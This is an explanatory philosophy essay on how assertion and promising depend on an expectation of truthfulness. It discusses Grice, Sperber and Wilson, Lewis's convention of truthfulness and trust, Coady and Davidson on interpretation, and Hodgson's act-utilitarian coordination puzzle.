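# Why a practice of statements depends on an expectation of truthfulness: assertion, promising and trust

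## What does it mean to say that statements depend on an expectation of truthfulness?

People learn most of what they know about distant places, past events and one another's plans from what others tell them, and they arrange much of their lives around what others promise to do. Many philosophers of language and ethicists think that telling and promising both depend on hearers expecting speakers to mean what they say. They disagree about what sort of dependence this is and how much would be lost without that expectation.

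A visitor stops a stranger in the street and asks the way to the station. "Left at the church," she says, "then straight on for five minutes." He turns left at the church, assuming without saying so that she knows the town, took a moment to get the route right, and isn't misleading him for fun. She assumes, also without saying so, that he will take her words as directions and act on them. If she thought he would ignore them, or go right because she had said left, she would hardly bother to work out the route.

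### The basic terms

The stranger made an assertion, meaning that she said something in order to put it forward as true. In the examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, "There is beer in the fridge" normally makes an assertion, while "Is there a beer in the fridge?" and "Put a beer in the fridge!" do not. A speaker also doesn't assert every part of what she says. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining. "Putting forward as true" is a rough criterion, since a guess also presents its content as true in some weaker way, but it separates the stranger's directions from questions and orders.

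Truthfulness means trying to say only what is true. It requires sincerity, saying only what one believes, and accuracy, taking care to get things right. For example, a stranger who confidently gives directions to a station that closed last year is sincere but has not taken enough care to be accurate.

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but his comrade really is there. The traditional definition of lying also requires that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement. The hearer doesn't have to believe it, so a girl who says she has no homework when she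 knows she does has lied even if nobody believes her.

A speaker who misleads, by contrast, causes a hearer to believe something false without asserting it. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler describes Judith, who finds her brother's cake disgusting and tells him, "This is the best dessert I've had all week." The only other dessert she has eaten that week was a burned baking experiment. Her sentence is true, but she knows he will take it as a compliment.

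A promise creates an obligation. If the stranger adds, "I promise I'll wait here in case you get lost," she owes the visitor something she did not owe him a moment earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises calls such obligations voluntary and says that, at least on first reflection, they seem to come directly from an act of will. J. L. Austin, the founder of speech act theory, compared insincere promises, which are made without the intention to keep them, to lies, which are told without belief. But a speaker can break a sincere promise later, whereas nothing she does later can turn a sincere assertion into a lie. *Promising* (Scanlon 1998) describes a separate dispute about where the obligation comes from. One side appeals to the rules of a social practice, and the other holds that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations are disappointed.

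Finally, trust differs from mere reliance. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will perform as needed. The visitor relies on his shoes, on the church standing where it stood yesterday, and on the stranger, but only the stranger could fail him in a way that he might resent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust draws the distinction with a line from the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, most later writers kept the betrayal and ignored the milder "let down", which is worth keeping because it describes a misdirected visitor rather well. Trust is therefore reliance together with the attitude that makes such resentment intelligible. Philosophers still argue over what else it involves, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy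 treats it as clear that a trustworthy person must be both competent and willing. In a speaker, competence and willingness amount roughly to accuracy and sincerity.

### Two senses of "expect"

Cockburn (2014) points out in *Trust in Conversation* that "expectation" has both an epistemological and an ethical reading. A predictive expectation is a belief that someone will do something. To have a normative expectation is to hold someone to a standard, so that failing to meet it counts as a fault even if everyone predicted the failure. A mother who has told her son to be home by eleven may be quite sure that he will come in at midnight. She can expect him at midnight in the predictive sense and still expect him home by eleven in the normative sense, without contradicting herself.

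A person can also predict something without holding anyone to a standard. A card player who has noticed that his opponent scratches an ear whenever he holds a bad hand will use the scratch as evidence, but the opponent does not owe it to him. Cockburn allows that a hearer may treat some speech in much the same way, for example by taking a weather forecaster's words as little more than evidence about the afternoon's weather. When one person tells another something face to face, however, the hearer usually believes it partly because he thinks the speaker is accountable for its truth. Cockburn takes that point from recent work on testimony, which means learning something because somebody says it. On the predictive reading, a visitor who follows a local's directions and ends up at the canal has had bad luck and should lower his estimate of the locals, whereas on the normative reading he has a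 complaint.

Because the predictive and normative expectations usually occur together, it is easy to argue for one and then assume the other. Showing that nobody would listen to speakers who were usually wrong establishes a need for the predictive expectation, but it does not yet establish that anybody owes anybody the truth. Conversely, if everyone acknowledged a rule against lying but nobody kept it, the normative expectation would remain, but the visitor would still be lost.

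### What exactly do hearers expect to be true?

The idea that hearers presume truthfulness is best known from Grice's (1975) *Logic and Conversation*, which treats conversation as a broadly cooperative activity governed by maxims. Under his maxim of quality, speakers should try to make their contribution true, and more specifically should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Grice gave special weight to the rule against saying what one believes false, because his other maxims, on informativeness, relevance and clarity, seem to apply only if speakers are assumed to follow it.

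Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that people often say things that are not strictly true, and nobody minds. Their example in *Loose Talk* (Sperber and Wilson, 1986) is Marie, who lives in Issy-les-Moulineaux, one block outside the city limits of Paris. At a party in London, Peter asks where she lives, and she answers, "I live in Paris." Her answer is false, but it does not mislead him. He gathers that she knows Paris, that she leads an urban life, and that he might look her up on his next trip. The literally true answer, "I live near Paris", might well have misled him, because he would have wondered why she said "near" and pictured suburban trains. But if Marie said "I live in Paris" at a meeting for a Paris local election, she would be lying, because there it matters which side of the boundary she lives on.

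On their account, hearers look for relevance, meaning enough worthwhile conclusions to justify the effort of listening. Peter draws the conclusions that matter to him, which are true, and doesn't go on to draw the false one about the city limits.

Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, argue that the maxim can't be rescued by saying that hearers expect only approximate truth, because no general margin of error fits the way people talk. "The lecture starts at five o'clock" can be acceptable if the speaker begins as much as ten minutes late. But if the lecture begins ten minutes early, people who arrive at five will feel misled, although the error is no larger. Wilson and Sperber also draw on three experiments from Sperber, van der Henst and Carles (2002), *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*. When a stranger in a public place asks people for the time, they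 tend to give it to the minute or round it to the nearest five, depending on how useful they think precision would be to the stranger. Some people with digital watches also round, even though this takes extra effort and makes the answer less exact.

These results are evidence against a rule of literal truth, but they do not show that hearers are indifferent to the truth, because a person who rounds 4:58 to five o'clock is trying to help. Wilson and Sperber concede that hearers expect relevant information, which must be true to count as information. They reject the claim that this expectation attaches to the literal meaning of the sentence, a claim they find both in Grice and in David Lewis's theory that a language rests on a convention of truthfulness and trust. Grice's wording leaves some room for the correction, since he asked for a true "contribution", and a contribution includes what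 a speaker gets across without literally saying it. So the expectation is best understood as covering whatever the speaker vouches for in the circumstances. For Marie, that is less than her words literally say at the party and exactly what they say at the election meeting.

### Three versions of the claim

A practice is a pattern of behaviour that a community's shared rules or expectations keep in place. The claim that the practice of making statements depends on an expectation of truthfulness can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

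On **the causal version**, the practice would decline if the expectation failed. Hearers would stop acting on what people told them, speakers would gain less by telling, and eventually few would bother. Promising would decline too once nobody planned around promises. The damage might extend to language itself. McLeod (2015), in *Notes to Trust*, records the suggestion that people can have language, or acquire it, only where they can trust others to use words correctly. A child who heard "dog" applied equally to dogs, cats and chairs would have trouble learning the word.

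This is an empirical claim about what would happen over time. A community would refute it if its members had long since stopped expecting the truth from one another but still informed one another by speech. Widespread lying would not refute it as long as people still mostly believed what they heard. It would also prove little if people kept informing one another for a short time after they stopped expecting the truth. Grice remarked that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies, so people could keep telling the truth out of habit for a while.

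**The rational version** is that without the expectation, a speaker has no reason to tell the truth and a hearer has no reason to listen. Wilson and Sperber open their paper with a mild form of this, as a platitude they mean to question, that if such expectations were not satisfied often enough, "there would be little point in communicating at all." Grice granted that people do follow his maxims, having learned to in childhood, but he hoped to show that it is also reasonable for them to do so. For a time he thought of conversation as a quasi-contract, like the understanding between two people mending a car together, but he gave the idea up because quarrels and letters do not fit it. He then proposed that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information must have an interest in exchanges that are profitable "only on the assumption" that people generally observe the maxims, though he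 was not certain he could establish this.

To refute the rational version, one needs a good reason to speak truthfully, or to listen, that remains when no one expects truthfulness. There are some candidates. A witness before a rigged court may tell the truth for the record or for her own conscience, with no hope that anyone will believe her. A hearer may listen closely to a known liar to find out what the liar wants him to think. In an old joke, Pavel tells Trofim on a train from Moscow that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar for saying this only to make him think of Minsk, when Pavel really is going to Pinsk. If Trofim is right, Pavel has told the truth in order to deceive. Conversely, a speaker sometimes says something false to a hearer who distrusts him so that the hearer will end up with a true belief.

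These cases show that "no point" is too strong, but they are compatible with a narrower claim about informing people. Where hearers expect falsehood, telling the truth is a poor way to inform them, and a speaker who wants to be helpful may have to say the opposite of what she believes. Informing them still depends on some predictable link between words and facts, but no longer on an expectation of truthfulness.

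**The constitutive version** is the boldest. It holds that without the expectation nothing would count as asserting or promising, just as pushing a piece of carved wood across a board is not moving a bishop unless the rules of chess are in force. On the causal version, losing the expectation would eventually end the practice, but people could still make assertions until then, whereas on the constitutive version their speech would stop being assertion as soon as the expectation was gone.

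Cockburn defends a view of this kind. He starts from a remark by the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup, "In its basic sense trust is essential to every conversation", and argues that hearers need trust even to take someone as having said something, before they can ask whether to believe it. He objects that Grice treats conversation as a means to ends such as exchanging information, when much of it (greetings, reminiscing, going over yesterday's match) has no such end or has one only as an excuse. Grice came close to a constitutive claim when he wrote, in a later epilogue that Wilson and Sperber quote, that false information "is not an inferior kind of information; it just is not information." But that claim is about information, and a lie may fail to inform and still be an assertion, since it has to be one to be a lie.

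A clear case of asserting or promising without the expectation would refute the constitutive version. The bald-faced lie seems to be such a case. Berstler describes a bank robber who says "I didn't rob the bank" when everybody present knows that he did. Nobody expects the truth from him in the predictive sense. Yet Berstler counts his words as an assertion because he treats them as settled for the purposes of the conversation, so he will contradict anyone who says he did it and won't mention the ski mask he wore during the robbery. If she is right, a speaker can make an assertion even when nobody predicts that he is being truthful. The normative expectation may well still hold in this example, since the people present can accuse him of lying. Philosophers disagree about whether a duty of truthfulness is part of the nature of assertion.

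The robber example also shows that a single case can settle little, because all three versions are about a practice as a whole and allow for many individual lies. A stranger who sends a visitor to the canal for fun does not refute any of them, and she could not play the trick if visitors did not generally believe the directions they get. Bluffing at a poker table does not refute them either, since everyone there knows that the usual expectation is off. None of the versions specifies how often speakers must be truthful. According to Wilson and Sperber's platitude, speakers must satisfy the expectation "often enough", and how often that is may well differ between a town where a visitor can ask a second person and one where he has a single chance to catch his train.

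## Could a language be used at all if its speakers were not mostly truthful?

If the people of a town gave false directions nearly every time, visitors would soon stop asking. The American philosopher David Lewis gave a detailed argument that truthfulness is part of using a language at all. On his theory, if the townspeople's statements no longer matched their beliefs, they would not be using English, even if their sentences sounded like English.

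### Lewis's six conditions

Lewis treats a language as a function, a rule that assigns a meaning to every sentence. English assigns rain to "it is raining". Another language could be identical except that it assigns snow to that sentence. There are endlessly many such languages, and nobody speaks most of them, so Lewis had to explain what it takes for a population to use one rather than another.

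According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*, Lewis held that a population uses a language when it has a convention of being truthful and trusting in that language. Speakers are truthful if they utter a sentence only when they believe what it means in the language, and hearers are trusting if they believe what the sentences they hear mean in it. Both words imply less here than in everyday use. A careless speaker who believes her own mistakes still counts as truthful, and a trusting hearer need not feel betrayed when the speaker turns out to be wrong.

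A convention solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people benefit from matching one another's choices and more than one choice would work. North Americans drive on the right. They would be just as safe if they all drove on the left, but each of them has good reason to keep right as long as the others do. Drivers maintain that convention because they want to avoid collisions, much as speakers maintain a language because they want to communicate.

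A regularity is a convention in a population when six conditions nearly always hold. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, restates them for a single sentence. For "it is raining" in an English-speaking village they come to roughly this:

1. Villagers say "it is raining" only when they believe that it is raining, and villagers who hear it come to believe that it is raining, unless they believed so already.
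2. They believe that the others do the same.
3. This belief gives them a reason to do so themselves. A woman who wants her neighbour to bring in the washing has a practical reason to choose these words, because she expects him to take them as a report of rain. He has a reason to believe her, because he expects people to say them only when they think it is raining.
4. They would rather everyone kept to this pattern than nearly everyone. One man who says "it is raining" whenever he sees fog is a nuisance to the rest.
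5. Another pattern could have done the same job. If everyone else said "il pleut", each villager would have reason to say that.
6. All the villagers know all of this, know that the others know it, and so on.

Hardly anyone reasons about truthfulness before mentioning the weather. Lewis (1976), in *Convention: Reply to Jamieson*, answers this worry with the example of eating soup. People use a spoon out of habit and seldom consider alternatives, but the habit lasts only because they expect others to use spoons and prefer to eat as others do. Lewis writes that if he ever expected other people to pour soup into their mouths through funnels, he would think of alternatives at once. An expectation of truthfulness can be unconscious in the same way. A villager who hears "it is raining" and reaches for her coat has not reasoned about the speaker's honesty, but if she learned that he said it whatever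 the weather, she would look out of the window first.

Condition 5 is the easiest to attack. Speaks reports an objection by Tyler Burge, who imagined people who have never met a foreigner and believe that God gave them the only possible language. They don't know that a different language would have worked as well, yet their words surely mean something. Lewis held that people can have the necessary preferences about alternatives without ever having considered them. That reply works less well for people who are convinced that there are no alternatives than for people who have never thought about the matter. Speaks says that the condition should be dropped. Lewis can drop it here without weakening his case, because it makes a language arbitrary and has no bearing on whether its speakers must be truthful.

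A more relevant difficulty is that many sentences never take part in any pattern of truthfulness and trust. Speaks gives the example of "You are the cream in my coffee", which people almost never say seriously. He also takes from John O'Leary-Hawthorne the sentence "The number of trees in Canada is odd", which nobody would believe more firmly for having heard it. Most English sentences are too long for anyone to utter. Lewis replied to this last point that one can extrapolate from the part of the language that people use to the part that they don't. The other sentences need similar treatment. People speak truthfully about trees, numbers and Canada in other sentences, and the words mean the same thing in O'Leary-Hawthorne's, although Speaks notes that this still requires an explanation of how to get from the meanings of sentences to the meanings of words. So the convention can't work one sentence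 at a time. A language may contain any number of sentences that nobody would believe if they heard them, provided that people use the same words truthfully elsewhere.

### Does trust add anything to truthfulness?

In *Convention* (1969), Lewis required only a convention of truthfulness for a community to use a language. In "Languages and Language" (1975), he added trust, which in his sense is the hearer's part of the arrangement. The addition matters because if a community could have a convention of truthfulness without trust, its use of the language would depend only on speakers' honesty, and what hearers expected would be secondary.

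Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, argues that trust comes with a convention of truthfulness. A convention requires more than a regularity in behaviour, since under condition 2 everyone must also believe that the others conform. So where there is a convention of truthfulness in English, everyone believes that the others say only what is true in English. To get a convention of truthfulness without one of trust, Schwarz has to imagine rather odd communities, such as one where everybody wants everybody to be truthful but some people do not want everybody to believe that everybody is.

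Lewis made the change because he thought that language should coordinate speakers with hearers, not just with other speakers, and because he wanted to allow for members of a community who never say anything. Schwarz answers the first point by noting that condition 2 already gives hearers a part. To allow for silent members, Lewis had to drop his 1969 requirement that being truthful in a language includes saying something in it now and then. Without that requirement, a man in Ohio who has never spoken Finnish counts as truthful in Finnish, since he has never said anything false in it, and he might seem to be a party to the Finnish convention. A trust condition excludes him because he does not believe what he hears said in Finnish. But on Schwarz's view the original conditions also exclude him, since he has no expectations about what Finns will say and when.

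In *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, Schwarz sharpens the complaint by arguing that the trust condition is redundant wherever it is correct. It is incorrect when speakers have unreliable opinions. If somebody says that elephants are remote-controlled robots, his hearers will conclude at most that he believes it, but they are still using English.

In the same post, though, Schwarz finds a gap in the argument that trust is redundant. He imagines a neighbourhood with no tigers, where everyone can be confident that the neighbours wave a red flag whenever a tiger attacks, simply because no tiger ever does. If that were enough for a convention, they would also have a convention of waving a blue flag when a tiger attacks, which he calls silly. A real convention would show in what people intend to do if a tiger attacks, and in what they expect others to do.

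The same point applies to speech. A woman may be certain that her neighbour will never falsely tell her that the bridge is down, because he never tells her anything. That is not trust, which would require that hearing him say it would make her more confident that the bridge is down. The expectation that lets people inform one another is therefore conditional: if a speaker says something, it is likely to be true. A general belief that speakers say nothing false does not guarantee this expectation, so trust adds a little more than Schwarz first allowed, as long as it makes an exception for speakers the hearer thinks are badly informed.

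### A community that always says the opposite

In an imaginary town, people speak what sounds like English but always say the opposite of what they believe. On wet mornings they tell one another that it is not raining, and everyone takes an umbrella. They seem to use a language well without being truthful at all.

Lewis discussed such cases in "Languages and Language" and replied that these people are truthful in a different language, which we can call anti-English. It has the same sentences as English, but each is true in anti-English exactly when it is false in English. The townspeople say "it is raining" only when they believe that it is dry, which is what the sentence means in anti-English, so they are truthful in it. Their hearers conclude that it is dry, so they are trusting in it. The other conditions also hold. Each of them has good reason to talk this way as long as the others do,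 and a newcomer who used ordinary English would mislead the others.

The reversal affects the whole language and is systematic enough for a visitor to write a dictionary. "Not" keeps its meaning, because "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are still opposites when both are reversed. The meaning of "and" changes, however. When the townspeople say "it is raining and it is cold", they believe that this is false in English, so they believe that it is dry or warm (or both). Since "it is raining" now means that it is dry and "it is cold" means that it is warm, "and" must mean "or". By the same reasoning, "or" means "and", and "every bus is late" means that some bus is on time.

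It is harder to say whether these people lie. In anti-English they believe what they assert, and they don't deceive one another. If they had begun the practice last night as a game, it would be natural to call them English speakers being ironic. Lewis proposed describing the language that ironic speakers actually use in two stages, first the literal language and then the systematic departures from it. Children who grew up in the town would not need the two stages, since they would simply learn that "it is raining" means that it is dry.

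Saying the opposite is also different from saying something false. If it is Tuesday, a speaker of anti-English can convey this by saying "it is not Tuesday". Someone who picks a falsehood at random may say "it is Friday", and a hearer who knows his habits then learns only that it isn't Friday. Hearers can learn even less when people do not reliably say false things either. Suppose it rains on half of all days and everyone, when asked, says either that it is raining or that it is not. If they speak the truth nine times in ten, hearing "it is raining" makes rain 90 per cent likely. If they say the opposite nine times in ten, the same words make dry weather 90 per cent likely, which is just as useful. If they do each half the time, the hearer learns nothing.

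Communication is at risk when what speakers say is unrelated to what they believe, rather than when they reliably say the opposite of what they believe. If their statements and beliefs are unrelated, they have no convention of truthfulness in English or in anti-English, a language in which each sentence means the negation of what it means in English. Hearers then can't learn anything about the weather from their weather reports.

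Lewis held that being truthful in a particular language is a convention, but that being truthful in whatever language one's fellows use is not, because it has no real alternative. Wherever a population uses a language, its members are on the whole truthful in that language. The opposite-speaking town is not a counterexample, because the theory assigns the town whatever language makes it truthful. But this makes the claim that language needs truthfulness weaker than it first appeared. It requires only that a people's sentences vary in some regular way with their beliefs, and that they know roughly how. They could meet this requirement and still do things that an outsider would take for lying.

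### Could visitors interpret a people whose reports were mostly false?

C. A. J. Coady, whose book *Testimony* (1992) defends the ordinary habit of believing what people say, reached a similar conclusion by imagining visitors to such a place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* presents a version in which Martians utter bits of language in response to things around them. An observer can work out what the utterances mean only by assuming that they refer to the things they accompany. The observer could not begin if the Martians' talk did not generally match their surroundings. Coady concluded that people can interpret reports only if the reports are generally reliable.

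Coady was arguing against David Hume's view that people are entitled to believe reports because they have observed that reports usually turn out true. If observation can confirm this, Coady argued, it could also have shown that reports are usually false. But if someone did find that most of what a people "reported" was false, it would be unclear why anyone should call those utterances reports.

The argument develops an idea of Donald Davidson's, another American philosopher, who asked how an interpreter could make sense of a wholly unknown language. Suppose a Martian says "blick" whenever a red light comes on. The word may mean that the light is red, and she may believe that it is. Or it may mean that the light is green, and she may be colour-blind or lying. Her behaviour alone cannot show which, because even a strange meaning will fit it if the interpreter attributes a strange enough belief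 to her. To work out what she means, the interpreter has to assume something about what she believes, and under Davidson's principle of charity the assumption is that she is mostly right. Pigden, in his *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, takes the claim to be that massive error and massive dishonesty are both conceptually impossible.

Visitors who applied charity to the opposite-speaking town would interpret it as Lewis does. Noticing that people say "it is raining" on dry days, they would translate the sentence as a remark about dry weather and never suspect the townspeople of lying. This is some evidence for Coady, since the only way to understand the town's reports is to find an interpretation on which most of them are true.

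People can be easy to interpret and still be poor sources of information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Peter Graham, who describes people who are honest and understand one another well but have bad memories or defective senses. Most of their beliefs and reports are false, except those about what is directly in front of them. The example refutes the claim that reports must be mostly true, but not the claim that speakers must be mostly sincere, because these people are always sincere. They can also see what is in front of them, which is presumably how they understand one another.

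Pigden gives a stronger example, in which brains have lived in vats since birth, connected to a shared virtual world. They honestly tell one another where the fruit trees are, and each report fits what the others then seem to see. They learn and teach a language although, Pigden says, everything they report is false, since there are no trees. One could reply that "tree" in their language means the things they meet in the virtual world, so their reports are true. Pigden anticipates this reply and supposes that the brains would despise such "truth" if they learned about their situation. It isn't obvious that their disappointment would settle what the word had meant all along, but the brains are sincere whether or not their reports are true.

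In his other example, a community does lie, habitually, to outsiders about its religion. Anthropologists understand the lies even while believing them, and later understand the real doctrines too, because they have already learned the language from honest talk about rain, food and relatives. Coady allowed for much of this. On Pigden's account, he ended by requiring agreement and honesty only about what is evident and observable, leaving room for error about the theoretical and the occult. Pigden finds the result "weaker and more equivocal" than Coady seems to realise, and he is right that it gives no general reason to believe what people say, since people who are honest about everyday things may still lie about others.

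### Can a convention secure sincerity?

Davidson agreed with Lewis that speakers must be mostly right to be understood, but he doubted that convention had much to do with it. *Communication and convention* (Davidson, 1985) opens by comparing speech with playing cards and with eating. Davidson observes that nobody can explain a card game without giving its rules, while eating can be explained without mentioning any, and he asks which of the two speaking resembles. He considers three kinds of theory. The first holds that a convention connects a sentence's grammatical mood with what the speaker intends to do by uttering it, so that the indicative goes with asserting. The second looks for a conventional use for each sentence, and the third holds that convention ties individual words to the things they apply to.

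Davidson argued that no sign could guarantee a speaker's sincerity. Suppose a language had a sign meaning "I sincerely assert this". Liars, actors and comedians would use it at once to make their performances more convincing. Davidson imagined an actor in a play about a fire who notices that the theatre really is burning. He shouts "Fire!" and adds that he means it, but the audience admires his acting, because anything he adds could have been in the script. Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, still lists it as an open question whether a natural language could contain an assertion sign and, if it could, whether it should.

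This is a good argument against any convention meant to guarantee or announce sincerity, but Lewis's convention does neither. It is a regularity that people nearly always follow, and a liar relies on their following it, much as a forger relies on people generally accepting banknotes. Money is still conventional even though forgers copy every mark on a banknote. The actor's trouble is also partly a matter of convention. The audience knows from the stage and the raised curtain not to take what he says as a report, and nothing he says within the play can change that.

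This reply does not resolve Davidson's broader doubt. In a later essay he discussed Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century comedy, who praises "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means an arrangement of epithets. Her hearers understand her even though no convention gives her words that meaning. They work it out from the situation and from what she is probably trying to say. Davidson concluded that shared conventions make communication easier but are not necessary for it. But the hearers still assume that Mrs Malaprop is trying to say something she believes. If they thought she was just as likely to be talking at random, they would have no reason to prefer "epithets" to any other word. The expectation of truthfulness in Lewis's account therefore remains even if the convention is dropped.

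### Jokes, fiction and hostile conversations

Many people speak English without trying to be truthful. Novelists describe murders that never happened, and comedians say that a horse walked into a bar. In "Languages and Language", Lewis handled these cases by limiting the convention to what he called serious communication situations. In such a situation, the speaker knows whether a certain sentence is true and the hearer doesn't. The hearer wants to know, the speaker wants him to know, and neither has any comparably strong wish about whether the speaker utters the sentence. All of this is common knowledge. A comedian's audience does not want to know whether there was a horse, so the convention doesn't apply to the comedian.

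Because a liar does not want her hearer to know the truth, she isn't in a serious communication situation either, although he thinks she is. She takes advantage of the limited convention without strictly breaking it. That convention is very easy to follow, since it requires only that people who want somebody to know something, and have no competing motive, choose words that will tell him. Philosophers who derive a duty not to lie from Lewis's convention therefore need the broader version, in which an ordinary lie counts as a violation.

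In "Lewis, Language, Lust and Lies" (1998), Max Kölbel used typical conversations to argue that speakers often do not have the relation to their own language that Lewis describes. Two people flirting in a bar, for example, may each exaggerate their salary and not much care what the other really earns. A suspect and a detective can talk in English for six hours without either wanting the other to learn anything useful.

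Jessica Keiser objects more generally to the underlying picture. In *Language without information exchange* (2020), she rejects what she takes to be the prevailing assumption, that language essentially serves the exchange of information between cooperative people. She agrees with Lewis that some convention links a community to its language, but she thinks he chose the wrong one. She had already criticized the standard view in *Coordinating with Language* (2016) for privileging assertion and being "overly idealized". She proposes, roughly, that people coordinate on using sentences to direct one another's attention. On this view, a sincere neighbour, a liar and an actor who all say "it is raining" are doing the same basic thing, which is to get their hearers to think of rain, whatever else they want from them.

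Lewis could reply that hostile and playful talk depends on the serious kind. The detective understands the suspect's alibi because both learned the words "home", "alone" and "Thursday" from people who were not trying to mislead them. This seems right about the suspect, but if serious situations are enough to keep a language going, they need not be common, and speakers would not have to be truthful most of the time. A village where nine remarks in ten were boasts, jokes, flattery or haggling could still be using English, as long as its people spoke truthfully when they wanted one another to know something, such as whether it was raining.

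Keiser's proposal would go further and take truthfulness out of the convention. But it leaves open how anyone comes to connect "it is raining" with rain and not with sunshine. Hearers must make that connection before the words can turn their attention to rain, and a child faces the same trouble as with "dog" if people do not use the words correctly. Stories can teach her some words. Most children learn "dragon" without hearing a true report of one. But they learn it from pictures and from descriptions such as "a big lizard that breathes fire", and such descriptions help only a child who already knows "big" and "fire", probably because somebody once used those words truthfully about something she could see.

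## If truthfulness pays only when it is expected, how can the expectation begin?

The people who teach a child the word "fire" mostly learned it from truthful speakers. But at some point, somebody must have used words truthfully before anyone had reason to expect truthfulness. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), the philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that perfectly rational and well-meaning people could never establish that expectation, because each would first need to know what the others expected.

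### Hodgson's argument

The people Hodgson imagined are act-utilitarians. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, which sets out his argument in steps, defines act-utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the agent could do. Hodgson's people always do what this view requires, and they all know this about one another.

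Suppose two of them meet in the street. The visitor asks whether the station is to the left or to the right, the stranger knows the answer, and both want him to catch his train. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The stranger will tell the truth only if doing so has the best consequences.
2. The truth will get the visitor to the station only if he believes it. If he is going to do the opposite of what she says, she should lie.
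3. So she has a reason to tell the truth only if she expects him to believe her.
4. He has a reason to believe her only if he expects her to tell the truth. By step 3, he must therefore expect her to expect him to believe her.
5. She knows this about him, he knows that she knows it, and so on. Nothing they know settles what either will do, so she has no reason to prefer the truth and he has no reason to believe her.

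Selfishness plays no part in this. The stranger would gladly tell the truth if it helped, but she can't work out whether it would.

Hodgson made a similar argument about promises. Promising to do something makes doing it more valuable only if the other person then counts on it more, and an act-utilitarian will count on it more only if he thinks the promise has made doing it more valuable. Hodgson concluded that act-utilitarians would lose the benefits of communicating and planning together, and would probably do worse than people who followed more specific moral rules. As MIT OpenCourseWare points out, this would not obviously show that act-utilitarianism is false, since it might be true even if people would do better not to live by it.

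Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, extends the puzzle from telling the truth and keeping promises to any act whose value depends on somebody's expecting it. For example, a shopkeeper who opens on Sundays does little good unless customers expect her to, and they will expect it only if they think she finds it worthwhile. Piper reduces the argument to two conditionals: if an act would do the most good, people expect it, and if people expect it, it would do the most good. She concludes that nobody can find out whether to do the act, because they would have to know each fact before the other.

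But the two conditionals hold both in a community where everyone tells the truth and expects it and in one where nobody does either, so they do not show that truthful act-utilitarians are impossible. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, complains that writers confuse the question of whether act-utilitarians who all act rightly must produce the best result as a group with the question of whether they can. Act-utilitarians can produce it, because if a group is already doing the best it can, no member could improve the result by acting differently alone, so every member is doing what act-utilitarianism requires.

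### Two answers and four

A small game shows why that isn't enough to get them started. A speaker tells the truth or lies, and a hearer believes or disbelieves her. Both score 1 if he ends up with the right answer and 0 if he doesn't. If there are four possible answers, a disbelieving hearer rules out the one he heard and picks at random among the other three.

| What happens | Average score with two answers | Average score with four answers |
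|---|---|---|
| She tells the truth and he believes her | 1 | 1 |
| She tells the truth and he disbelieves her | 0 | 0 |
| She lies and he believes her | 0 | 0 |
| She lies and he disbelieves her | 1 | 1/3 |

When there are only two possible answers, a lie that the hearer disbelieves works as well as a truth that he believes. If the station is on the left and the stranger says "right", the visitor still gets there by going left. People who always did this would be like the town where everyone says the opposite, which Lewis counted as truthful in a language of its own. The speaker and hearer therefore have two equally good ways to communicate, and no reason to choose one over the other. If the speaker thinks the hearer will believe her with probability *q*, she expects telling the truth to succeed with probability *q* and lying to succeed with probability 1 − *q*. Telling the truth is better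 only if *q* is more than 1/2.

Now suppose the visitor asks which of four platforms his train leaves from. The truth still scores *q*, but a lie scores only (1 − *q*)/3, because a visitor who disbelieves it must guess among the other three platforms. The truth therefore scores higher than a lie when *q*, the chance of being believed, is above 1/4. If *q* is 1/2, the truth scores 1/2 and a lie scores 1/6.

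One of Peter Singer's replies in "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?" (1972) is that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many, so the truth is more likely to help even if the hearer has only a fifty-fifty chance of believing it.

An MIT OpenCourseWare handout objects that some questions have only two answers, such as whether there is a late train out of the city on Monday evenings. Singer suggested that one could reword any question to allow more. The handout tries this by adding to each answer that the moon is, or is not, made of cheese. This adds more false answers, but one that is wrong only about the moon won't make anyone miss a train, so the speaker and hearer can ignore the part about the moon, which leaves two answers.

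Singer's reply also depends on the fifty-fifty chance. A visitor with no idea how the stranger's words relate to the facts might ignore them and pick a platform at random. He would then go to the platform she named one time in four, which is the threshold, so she would do as well by lying as by telling the truth. With four answers, even a slight inclination to believe her favours the truth, but something must still give the visitor that inclination.

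A community could also get stuck in the worse of the two arrangements. If speakers always lie and hearers always disbelieve them, they succeed one time in three, and a speaker who alone switched to telling the truth would never succeed. Games in which two people want to match each other's choices, and one match is better for both, are now called Hi-Lo. Hodgson was the first to notice their odd features. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, gives the example of two footballers. If both go left, their team has a 10 per cent chance of scoring, if both go right it has an 11 per cent chance, and otherwise it has none. Their coach tells them to go right. One player answers that going right is good only if his teammate does too, and that the coach hasn't given the teammate a reason to go right either.

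Most people find the footballers' problem very easy. One explanation is team reasoning, which Sugden credits Hodgson with helping to found. On this account, the players ask "What should we do?" instead of each asking what he should do given his guess about the other. Players who reason this way go right, and a speaker and a hearer who reason this way choose truth and belief when there are four answers.

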